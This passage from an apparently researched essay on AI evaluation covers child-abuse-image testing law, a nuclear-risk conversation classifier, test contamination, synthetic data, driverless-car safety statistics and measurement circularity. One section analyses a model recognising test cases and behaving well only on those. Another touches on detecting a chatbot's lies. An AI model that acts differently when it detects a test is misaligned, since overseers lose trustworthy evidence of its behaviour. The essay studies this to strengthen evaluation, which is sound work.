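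### Should the tests be compulsory?

Section 111 does not oblige developers to test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) reports that Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but argued that testing "cannot be optional". The IWF, which hopes to be an authorised tester, points out in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". It wants a mandatory assessment before any AI system reaches the market.

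Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed an amendment to the bill in the House of Lords. It would have made providers of online services, including generative AI models, assess how likely people were to use them to create child abuse images. Under the text published by UK Parliament, a provider covered by the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom. Kidron told the Lords that the provider would then have had 14 days to reduce the risk, and that the National Crime Agency would have dealt with companies outside the Act.

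Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a copy of the 2 March debate, records the objections to the amendment. The minister argued that it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and that a separate government amendment on chatbots would work better. Kidron replied that officials could not confirm that the chatbot amendment covered generative models in general. The opposition's spokesman supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a superficial one. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

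Kidron and the charities have the stronger argument about incentives. A company that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to apply for permission to test for it. The EU's optional exception for bias testing has the same weakness. But the spokesman's question about standards was fair, because the amendment required a risk assessment, which a company could arguably have written without generating any images.

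Compulsory testing would also be hard to combine with a short list of authorised testers. The government would have to authorise every developer the duty covered, including small ones with little experience of handling such material, or those developers would have to send their models to an organisation on the list. The second option seems safer and would give a more independent result, but the listed organisations would need enough staff to keep up with new models.

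Even a compulsory test before release would apply only to the version that the developer released. Offenders can download open-weight models, which run on a user's own computer, and train them further on abuse images. AISI acknowledges that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent this. The adapted versions may behave quite differently from the one tested.

### A nuclear test built without sharing secrets

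People who know nuclear weapons secrets are best placed to judge whether a chatbot reveals them, but they can't put those secrets in a test, because a question paired with its correct answer would itself be weapons knowledge. The developer has the model and the users' conversations but can't reliably identify which technical answers are dangerous.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, have tried two ways around this. The first was to have NNSA specialists test the model in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they began trying to make Claude 3 Sonnet give out dangerous information in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in such an environment. Experts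 there can compare the model's answers with classified facts, but they generally can't publish the answers, so outsiders learn little more than the verdict.

The second project produced a detector that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. This takes more than a search for the word "uranium", because students and engineers have ordinary reasons to ask about nuclear technology. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the NNSA, after a year of attacking the models, drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons. Anthropic could use the list without seeing the classified knowledge behind it.

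Anthropic says it then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, each with an expected label, and ran them through the detector. It sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic adjusted the detector in response, and they repeated the cycle. The partners needed to exchange only the list of signs, the artificial prompts, the scores and the experts' comments, not the NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users.

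The detector was right 96% of the time, and the partners validated it with more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the 96% comes from 300 independent prompts, the margin of error puts the true figure between about 93% and 98%. It could be lower if the detector was tuned on the same prompts that produced its final score. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms, which have very different consequences.

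The labels are probably the strongest part of this test, since few people outside the NNSA could have checked them. The test is weaker on realism, because people who want to build a weapon may spread their questions over several conversations or disguise them as coursework, and a few hundred artificial prompts can include only the disguises that somebody thought of.

The test also measures only the detector. A perfect score would show that Anthropic could spot worrying conversations, but not how much Claude could help the people having them. To learn that, a regulator would need the results of the attacks on the model itself.

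Nuclear weapons are easier in one way, because a single agency holds the secrets and employs the people who can check the labels. Much of the biological knowledge that worries regulators is spread across universities, companies and published papers. A government could still ask a group of cleared biologists to do what the NNSA did, but it would first have to decide whose judgement counts. It would also have to keep the test secret, since questions that separate harmless from dangerous biology would help readers identify the dangerous part.

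### Conversations that only the developer can read

Anthropic used artificial prompts partly to protect its users' privacy, a spokesperson told FedScoop. As a result, the NNSA confirmed the detector's performance only on artificial conversations. The evidence for real conversations is Anthropic's own statement that it has deployed the detector on Claude's traffic and that early data suggest it works well there. This may well be true, but the company gives no error rate, and an outsider would need the conversations to calculate one.

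In these examples, developers gave outsiders access to their models and internal evidence more readily than to their users' conversations. The NNSA got a model in 2024 and a detector's scores in 2025. METR got extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The UK's new testing power can protect a tester who generates illegal material, but it gives nobody a right to see what users have asked for. Kidron's amendment would have made companies report risks to Ofcom without letting Ofcom see the conversations.

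Developers have good reasons for this caution. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and these details can still identify them after their names are removed. A less respectable reason is that the records may show failures that companies would rather not publicise.

Even an auditor with full access to the data would struggle to find the concerning conversations that a detector missed. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations about nuclear topics are concerning, and that the detector correctly classifies 96% of both the concerning and the harmless ones. It will flag 96 concerning conversations and about 40,000 harmless ones. An auditor who read a few hundred flagged conversations would find that nearly all were false alarms. But the four missed conversations would be scattered among about 960,000 unflagged ones, and an auditor who read 10,000 of those at random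 would have about a 4% chance of finding even one.

Auditors therefore need different data for the two kinds of error. To measure false alarms, they could read a small random sample of flagged conversations on the developer's premises, with identifying details removed, and take away only their counts. To measure missed threats, they could, with the developer's general consent, send 200 concerning conversations of their own through ordinary accounts without revealing which accounts. They would later ask which conversations the detector had flagged. This would at least check that the detector runs on live traffic as the developer claims, though the conversations would be as artificial as the NNSA's.

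A third arrangement would reverse the one used in the nuclear project. The auditor would give the developer a detector, and the developer would run it on real conversations and return the totals. Nobody outside the company would read users' conversations. However, the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the right program on all the data, and the detector would make mistakes.

### Tests that stop working once they are public

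Sometimes a tester is free to publish a dataset but has good reason not to, because of contamination: published questions can end up in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share s of the others right, its score will be

score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that would get 60% on unfamiliar questions and has memorised 30% of the answers will therefore score 72%.

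The danger of memorised answers depends on what the test measures. If it measures a dangerous ability, they make the model look more capable than it is, and a regulator will be too cautious. Memorised answers make the model look safer than it is when the test measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. A developer may have trained the model to refuse exactly the requests in the public test, and it may still comply with a reworded one. Emmerson and colleagues leave the original wording of each case out of their safety index for this reason.

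A tester can measure the effect of contamination by writing new questions of equal difficulty and comparing the two scores. In the example, the gap is 12 points, and the tester would need about 240 questions in each set for an 80% chance of detecting it, based on the formula for comparing two groups. A gap of 3 points would require about 4,100 in each. Small amounts of contamination are therefore hard to prove, and a tester who finds a gap also has to rule out that the new questions are harder.

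Keeping a test's questions secret does not fully protect it, because the scores also reveal information. McGregor and Hostetler warn that engineers can start fitting a system to a test just by comparing the scores of several versions. They want the people who hold the test data to control the release of scores as well.

The Facebook deepfake contest, in which 35,109 models competed on the same 4,000 public videos, gives some idea of how much luck can raise the top score when many models are tested on the same data. If every model had had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors had been independent, the luckiest would have scored about 82.6%. The eventual winner's accuracy was about 17 points lower on the hidden videos than on the public ones, so luck explains little of the drop. Entrants could have gained more by repeatedly adjusting their models to the public scores, but the hidden set also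 contained different kinds of video, which may explain part of the drop.

### Secrecy or scrutiny

Keeping a test set private preserves the value of its questions. McGregor and Hostetler also argue that if engineers could have seen the data, nobody can verify that they haven't used it, even if they were honest. This matters most for well-known tests, where a record score brings prestige or money.

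But secrecy also makes a test's flaws harder to detect. Outsiders could find the flaws in METR's tasks and in MMLU only because the data were public. If the data had been private, the scores would have looked just as precise.

Renewing a test regularly gives some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication. A tester can keep questions secret for a year, then publish them and write new ones, so that outsiders can check the old test even though they can't see the current one. McGregor and Hostetler give a separate reason to renew tests, which is that the world changes. An app that classifies photographs needs new test images when manufacturers release phones with different cameras. But renewal adds to the cost of testing, which is already high for long tasks, and makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's. Outsiders also can't check a test until it is retired, and by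 the time they find an error, developers may have released several models on the basis of its results.

A method that takes less work is to split the questions at random before publishing anything, then publish one half and keep the other private. Because the split is random, outsiders can judge the quality of the whole set from the public half, and the two halves are about equally difficult. If models later do much better on the public half, the tester can use the gap to estimate contamination without writing new questions. This will be an underestimate if training on the public half also helps models answer similar questions in the private half. For most properties that regulators care about, this method seems the best compromise, provided the test is large enough to split.

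Releasing half of a dataset as a sample doesn't work for material that nobody may publish, such as child abuse images or classified nuclear facts. The alternative is controlled access, in which a second qualified group inspects the data under the same restrictions as the first. The UK government could do this by authorising two organisations to test the same model separately and compare their results. Two groups with similar training may have the same blind spots, but they would at least catch careless labels and scoring mistakes.

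Controlled access has to cover the model too. Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send any secret question to the company whose product is being tested. The developer can promise not to store the question, but the tester usually can't check. McGregor and Hostetler propose that, within a company, the engineers hand over the finished model to a separate team, which runs it on data the engineers never see. The NNSA had a similar arrangement with an outside company when it tested Claude in a top secret environment. Few auditors could ask for this, because a developer would have to trust them with a copy of its most valuable product.

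## Needing data from use before use is allowed

A new system has no data from real use on which to test it, the problem that McGregor and Hostetler call the data paradox. It rests on four premises:

1. To approve a system, a regulator needs evidence of how it behaves in real use.
2. That evidence requires data like those of real use.
3. Such data come only from deployment.
4. Nobody may deploy a system without approval.

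If all four premises were true, no new system could properly win approval. Yet new systems reach the market all the time, in some cases because a premise is too strong and in others because people approve systems without the evidence they ought to have.

### Where the premises are weak

Premise 1 describes the evidence a careful regulator would want, but the law does not always require it. When Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) wrote, US federal vehicle standards did not address automated driving. A driverless car could meet every standard and still drive into a wall, and its maker would not have needed an exemption to sell it. Regulators who never ask for evidence avoid the circular requirement, but the public then learns how the system behaves through its use.

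Premise 2 is false for systems that engineers can check against almost every situation they could face. McGregor and Hostetler give the example of the collision avoidance system in airliners, which recommends evasive manoeuvres when two aircraft get too close. Engineers can check it against nearly every realistic encounter, so they do not need a sample of real near-collisions. They cannot do this for software that takes speech, photographs or free text, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

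Testers who reuse old data or make artificial data deny premise 3. Their case depends on how closely those data resemble real use.

Premise 4 is too strong in two ways. First, under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems and will not need a regulator's permission. They still face the same problem, though, because they have to test on representative data. Second, and more usefully, a regulator can approve a system in stages, allowing a little use and looking at the results before allowing more.

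### Data collected for other purposes

McGregor and Hostetler's examples of substitute data include photographs from Flickr and labels from paid crowd workers. They also mention a telephone answering service that Google ran from 2007 to 2010, mainly to collect speech for transcription software. Google was thus able to record real callers, with their accents and bad phone lines, before it had a finished product.

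A tester can sometimes check in advance whether such data resemble those from the intended use. A hospital that wants to buy a program for reading X-rays can compare the X-rays it already has from last month with those in the test set by patients' age, type of machine and share of people who are ill. A stricter check is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does no better than guessing, the images are alike in every respect that the classifier could pick up. If it succeeds, someone has to find out whether the difference matters.

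This works only under certain conditions:

- The inputs exist before the system does. X-rays and job applications do, but conversations with a new kind of chatbot do not.
- The system's arrival does not change the inputs. A patient's lungs stay the same whichever program examines them, while people who want to get past a toxicity filter change their spelling.
- The records contain whatever determines the right answer.

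The property company Zillow had trouble with the last of these and probably with the second. In 2021 it lost an average of more than $80,000 on each home it bought based on a valuation algorithm. McGregor and Hostetler attribute this partly to missing information. The algorithm used only facts available for millions of homes, while each seller knew the full condition of their home.

A test on past sales could easily have missed the problem. Suppose the algorithm values a group of similar houses at $400,000 each, but half are worth $440,000 and half $360,000 because of their condition. On past sales, its valuations are right on average. When the company offers every owner $400,000, only those with the worse houses have a good reason to accept, and it loses $40,000 on each purchase. No archive of ordinary sales would be representative of the houses the company buys, because its offers affect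 which owners sell to it. The company could have discovered the problem fairly cheaply by making a few offers and inspecting the houses whose owners accepted.

### Tests that an AI model writes

If no suitable data exist, a tester can ask an AI model to write some. This is quick and cheap, and the data can cover any subject. But artificial data were a poor guide in Facebook's deepfake contest, even though the company filmed real people to make them.

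*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI-written tests favour the model that wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language, in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, with instructions to vary the topic, length and style. All three models then translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote a passage also scored its translations. On average over four languages, each model ranked itself first.

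The table shows how many places higher each model ranked in its own test than in the other two models' tests. In the right-hand column, a separate scoring program judged the translations.

| Model | Writes and scores the test | Only writes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Claude's advantage came mostly from scoring its own work, whereas GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage when it only wrote the passages. Separate scoring therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the other two models' rankings are also only a proxy for true quality, so these figures measure self-preference rather than error.

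The bias arose partly because each model's passages were too similar. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's passages and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating the same phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive passages better than other models did. Choosing more varied passages reduced the bias, though more for some models than for others.

The bias was smaller or harder to detect in languages that the models write well. This is a problem for testers who hope to fill gaps with AI-written tests, because they need artificial cases most where real ones are scarce, and those are often the subjects on which models have the least training data and write the most uniform text. An advanced model can still rank much weaker ones reliably, because the differences in quality are then larger than the bias.

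### Simulated people

Testers who need people's reactions sometimes ask a language model to answer as if it were, say, a 35-year-old manager in a bank. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents and asked them to answer 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. They compared the models' answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees who had completed the same questionnaire.

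The researchers gave each set of answers a combined score for how well it reproduced the real patterns, including the spread of answers, the links between them and the differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81. A standard statistical formula, fitted to other employees' answers without any language model, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

The averages for some groups were roughly right. When the researchers changed a profile from an ordinary employee to a manager or back, the answers changed by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real people in those roles. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44.

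The simulation was much less accurate for individuals. Each simulated person used a narrower range of answers than a real one, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. A formula trained on simulated answers predicted real employees' responses less accurately than guessing the average for everyone. The simulated answers also showed statistically significant relationships in four of seven cases where the real ones showed none.

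A tester could reasonably use simulated people to try out a questionnaire or guess the direction of an effect. They are a poor choice for finding rare failures, because a system is most likely to fail on unusual people, whom the simulation tends to underrepresent. The comparison may slightly understate how well the models simulate people, because the sample was small and three-quarters female, and the employees answered during Lithuania's first Covid lockdown, when their attitudes to change may have been unusual.

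### Do realistic synthetic data need real data first?

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) repeats a well-known objection to synthetic data: imitating some part of the world requires real data about it, which are the data that the synthetic data were meant to replace. If the objection is right, synthetic data do not refute premise 3 and only hide the circularity.

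Roig's own benchmark shows that some tests can be built without deployment data. It tests whether AI systems can find and combine facts in company documents. A program first fills a database with invented facts, such as landlords, tenants and rents, and then uses templates to turn them into leases. The correct answer to every question therefore exists before any document does, and no AI model writes the text. Roig needed to know what leases look like and how companies are organised, partly to avoid errors such as giving the same department several different managers, which can happen when a program invents each document separately. But people had this knowledge long before anyone deployed an AI system to read leases.

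A tester cannot know from general knowledge which questions employees will ask, which mistakes their documents contain, or how common each kind is. A tester also cannot judge simulated data without real data to compare it with. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 sets of plausible questionnaires from simulated employees, and could measure how far these fell short only because they also had answers from real employees.

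So the objection is strong against using synthetic data to estimate how often a system will fail in use, but weak against using it to find failures, because the cases then only have to be possible. Roig similarly presents success on the benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for success in real use. On this view, a tester doesn't need realistic data to reject a system, which limits premise 2.

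Even "necessary" is slightly too strong, because a system might fail on some oddity of the templates but handle real leases well. Some failures are still informative, even though the leases are artificial. The best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly on collections of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) but did considerably worse on longer ones, which would matter to a company with long documents.

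According to McGregor and Hostetler, companies increasingly use simulated data to improve a system but still evaluate it on a sample from the real world.

### When a model recognises the test

Artificial data cause another problem if the system can tell them from real data and behaves differently. The two are often easy to tell apart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier to separate simulated questionnaires from real ones, and its median AUC across the models was 0.99, close to perfect. Xu and colleagues found that one model's passages resembled each other more than they resembled another model's, even on different topics. They also cite earlier evidence that language models can recognise their own writing, which may help explain why models score it generously.

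This shows that artificial text can contain clues and that models can use at least some of them, but it does not prove that a model would notice a safety test in the middle of a conversation and change its behaviour.

Even partial recognition can weaken a test a great deal. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test cases and behaves well on all of those, but otherwise fails at its true rate p. The tester sees a failure rate of only (1 − r) × p. If n cases produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on p of

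3 / (n × (1 − r))

instead of 3/n. With 3,000 cases and no failures, the limit is 0.1% for a model that recognises none of them and 1% for a model that recognises 90%. A tester who has no idea of r cannot give a limit at all.

The tester could estimate r by mixing artificial conversations with real ones and asking the model to sort them. This again requires real conversations, which developers rarely let outsiders read. The result would be a lower bound, since the model might recognise more tests than its answers show.

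A developer replacing an old chatbot can avoid much of this problem by testing the new model on questions that users asked the old one, but a developer of an entirely new product has no such questions to use.

### Widening use in stages

McGregor and Hostetler's other remedy is to start with a narrow use and widen it as data come in. In one of their invented cases, a firm wants to sell a device in 30 countries but has suitable data from only one. It sells the device there and runs pilot programmes in the other 29. A rival ships to all 30, does badly in 29 and has to recall its product everywhere, including the country where it worked.

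Premise 4 does not apply to staged deployment, because the firm does not need full approval for a small pilot. Somebody still has to decide that the pilot is safe enough, but that decision can rest on weaker evidence because the pilot exposes fewer people to the system.

If a system has caused no serious harm in n uses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of serious harm at 3/n. If the next stage allows k times as many uses, a system at that limit would cause about 3k serious harms, however large n was. Doubling the number of uses could therefore bring up to about six serious harms, and a tenfold expansion up to about 30. A cautious regulator should consider how fast use grows as well as how long the record is.

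This calculation assumes that the new uses resemble the old ones, so the system has to stay within the scope that its developer tested. McGregor and Hostetler cite a shopping mall robot that went down an escalator and struck a person. Anyone there could have seen that the escalator was out of bounds, but engineers need data that mark it as such before they can test whether a robot will avoid it. McGregor and Hostetler suggest software that compares incoming data with the test data and alerts staff when the two diverge, for instance when a voice assistant starts receiving speech in new accents.

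### Driverless cars

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they do better.

Measuring their death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. According to GlobalSpec, a trade publication that summarised the report, RAND found that an estimate accurate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by 100 cars. The margin of error on a count of N rare events is about 1.96/√N of the count, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same fleet would need about 12 and a half years to drive the 275 million miles needed to set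 a limit. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

RAND recommended combining road tests with simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies, and adopting rules that could change as the technology developed. A staged release followed. By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

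| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Waymo did the comparison itself, but it took the crashes from reports that federal rules require and publishes a list of them so that other researchers can repeat the work. One debatable step was raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

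The evidence arrived much sooner than RAND's figures might suggest, because injuries are much more common than deaths. By October 2023, after 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had a clear result. Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, or about three crashes over that distance instead of 20. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been anywhere between roughly 56% and 97%, but even the lower figure favoured the driverless cars. The later estimate of 82% falls within that range. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used data from 56.7 million miles, enough to examine 11 types of crash separately.

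How Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths is still an open question. Its main comparison does not count deaths separately from serious injuries. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its own human benchmarks.

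A developer has to gather some of the evidence again in each new city. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury, where human drivers would have had about two. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the record doesn't yet show that the cars do better. For injuries of any kind, the record is already convincing, with about seven crashes where human drivers would have had 55. None of the five places has much snow, so the 271 million miles driven there are little evidence of how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

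The record also could not have justified the first driverless trip. Waymo presents it as a check after the fact and uses a separate set of methods, its safety case, to decide whether the cars are ready. So the driverless cars did not disprove the paradox. Waymo judged on other evidence that a small release was acceptable, and US federal vehicle standards left it largely free to go ahead. Later data showed that the judgement had been good.

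### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The EU AI Act includes a version of staged release. Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. If the developer meets the conditions, such a test does not legally count as placing the system on the market, so premise 4 does not apply to it.

The developer must submit a plan to the national authority, which normally has 30 days to object. If the authority does not respond, the developer may go ahead unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Qualified staff must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it, and must suspend or end the test unless it fixes the problem at once. The developer is liable for any damage under the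 usual laws.

In July 2026 the European Union extended this option from listed uses such as hiring to products such as medical devices. Each member state can decide whether to allow such tests for products with their own approval systems, which include cars and now machinery. By August 2027 every member state must also run at least one "regulatory sandbox", in which developers work under an authority's supervision and can sometimes test on real users.

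People who take part in real-world tests must give informed consent. Under *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer must first explain the test's purpose and any inconvenience it may cause. Requiring consent protects participants but makes the data less representative, because people who distrust the system will tend to refuse. Law enforcement tests are exempt where asking for consent would make the test impossible. Exempt tests must have no negative effect on the people concerned, so they can produce little direct evidence about how the system harms them.

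The time limit restricts what a developer can learn. An employer with 200 applicants a month would have 2,400 after a year. If they came equally from two groups, there would be 1,200 in each, but a good chance of detecting a five-point gap in success rates requires about 1,560 in each.

The requirement that decisions be reversible is a good safeguard for a hiring program, since a human can overrule its ranking. It is hard to see how a developer could meet this requirement for a car that has to brake for a child. Pedestrians also cannot realistically consent to every test vehicle that passes.

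### Who bears the risk

The people who face the early risks are often not the ones who gain most. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but they also expose nearby cyclists who had no say. The residents of the first few cities with these taxis supply the evidence that everyone else later relies on.

RAND's researchers argued that if regulators hold back a car that is safer than human drivers until it is nearly perfect, people will die in the meantime in crashes it could have prevented. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), which announces one of their reports, notes that more than 35,000 people died in US crashes in 2015. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) provided a way to explore this trade-off, in which accepting small risks early may bring larger gains later because the technology improves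 with use.

Waymo's figures fit this argument. The company counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. People outside the cars benefited too, with seven injury crashes involving pedestrians instead of 93 and nine involving cyclists instead of 65. A regulator who had demanded proof of the effect on deaths before the first release would have given up those gains.

But this argument relies on hindsight about one company. When the first cars were released, nobody could be sure they would do better than human drivers, and a developer with worse cars could have made the same case for a small release. If the company controls the release, it decides how much risk other people should accept while it profits from expansion. The argument is much stronger if the regulator sets the size of each stage in advance, sees the crash reports and can stop the release.

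### Learning from incidents

Even a careful release will produce some failures. McGregor and Hostetler want developers to save the inputs that led to each failure, along with what the system should have done, and test every later version on them. For the navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires, the test would use the traffic data from the day of the fire, and the correct response would be either a route around the fire or a warning. If nobody kept the inputs, the developer can write artificial cases that match the circumstances, which is easier than inventing a failure without a real example.

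A developer can also exclude the situation from the system's scope. Google's image software sometimes labelled Black people as gorillas, and the company responded by blocking the label. This reliably prevents the insult, but the software may still confuse the images. Amazon went further and abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

A collection of incidents is a useful test set, but it is biased towards harms that people notice. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report. If a hiring program ranks a woman too low, she gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant and may never suspect that anything went wrong. Developers who rely on incidents will therefore learn more about obvious harms than about discrimination, even if discrimination is more common.

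A list of incidents does not give a failure rate, because fifty reports could come from 50,000 uses or 50 million. McGregor and Hostetler recommend adding statistics about the conditions of use to the test data, so that testers can check whether an incident can happen and estimate how likely it is.

Engineers may also fix the saved cases one by one without solving the general problem. If they see the exact misspellings that got past a toxicity filter, they can add them to a list, but users will think of others. This is another reason to keep the test data from the engineers. McGregor and Hostetler would give them separate data that imitates it.

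### Harms too grave to learn from once

Learning from failure is reasonable if each failure is limited and the developer can prevent a repetition, but it makes no sense for a harm such as a pandemic, where a single occurrence would be a disaster.

The rule of three implies that gathering direct evidence about such harms always risks causing them. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses takes three million uses without that harm. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, those uses would cause about three harms. Likewise, RAND's 275 million miles would involve about three deaths at the human death rate. Society accepts three deaths in that much driving every day, but nobody would run an experiment that might cause three pandemics.

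A regulator can look at less serious events that tend to come before the most serious ones. Fewer road injuries probably mean fewer road deaths, though an automated driver could have fewer small crashes than people do and still occasionally make a fatal mistake that a person would not. Testers can check whether a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon can perform the necessary steps, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. Such tests depend on artificial cases and have all the weaknesses of those cases.

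Restricting the system is more dependable where it is possible. McGregor and Hostetler argue that a system should not operate in circumstances where nobody can measure the risk of harm. For example, a developer can deny an AI agent access to laboratory equipment and widen its access only when there is evidence about the specific danger. Widening access in stages works only if the developer can also reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so an open-weight release has no trial stage.

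For some decisions, neither use nor testing can supply the evidence in time. McGregor and Hostetler point out that a risk is not by itself a reason to keep a system off the market, since collision avoidance saves many aircraft even though it cannot prevent every collision. That argument is persuasive when the worst outcome would have happened without the system. If the system could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise occur, the regulator has to decide who should get the benefit of the doubt, and more pre-release test data may not settle that question.

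## Needing a reliable detector to label the data that test it

Real-world use eventually gives a developer the data that a new system lacks, but those data are unlabeled. A company may have a million conversations with its chatbot and not know in which of them the chatbot lied. The company could run a lie detector on them, but to test the detector, it needs replies that it already knows to be honest or lies, and so it needs another reliable way to tell them apart.

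Unlike the data paradox, this circle does not go away with time. Another million unlabelled conversations would leave the company where it started.

### Which thermometer is right?

Early makers of thermometers had the same difficulty. Suppose someone fills three tubes with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at 0 in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between the marks evenly. The liquids expand differently, so the thermometers give different readings everywhere except at the two marks.

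| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To learn which liquid expands evenly with temperature, a thermometer maker would have to know the true temperatures, which takes a thermometer. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, breaks it into four steps. We want to measure X. We cannot observe X, so we infer it from something observable, Y. The inference needs a law that connects X and Y. But we cannot test that law without already knowing X. With a lie detector, X is whether the model is lying and Y is the detector's reading.

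In 1772 De Luc published an attempt to test thermometers without already having a reliable one. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. On his scale of 80 degrees, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, so he chose mercury. His calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected that the mixtures proved little until someone settled that point, and nobody could settle it without a good thermometer.

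In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers against a weaker requirement, that instruments of the same type agree with each other. Any type that gives true temperatures must meet it. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass showed 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass showed 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340.

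Regnault's test had the great advantage of needing almost no theory of heat, but it could only eliminate candidates. Two types of thermometer could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree, and the test would not show which to believe.

Chang's general answer is that standards improve by successive correction, which he calls epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast's summary of an interview with him describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. People began with their sense of hot and cold. They built instruments that roughly agreed with it, then trusted the instruments when the two conflicted, and used those instruments to build better ones. Regnault even put a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to correct for a small amount of air in its thin tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because any error in that correction would have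 been small.

Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, treats this circularity as part of the wider problem of how to link a theoretical quantity to a procedure for measuring it. Testing a theory of mass requires measurements of mass, and trusting those measurements requires some theory of mass. Earlier philosophers tried to break the circle by definition. Ernst Mach, for example, held that there is no fact about which liquid expands more evenly until people choose a standard. Chang and Bas van Fraassen accept the circle but argue that it is not vicious, because each round can make theory and instruments fit together better.

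Tal doubts that this works as well for psychological measures such as well-being questionnaires, where people disagree about what is being measured and their ethical judgements affect how they define it. Deception seems closer to well-being than to temperature in this respect.

### What would make a reply deceptive?

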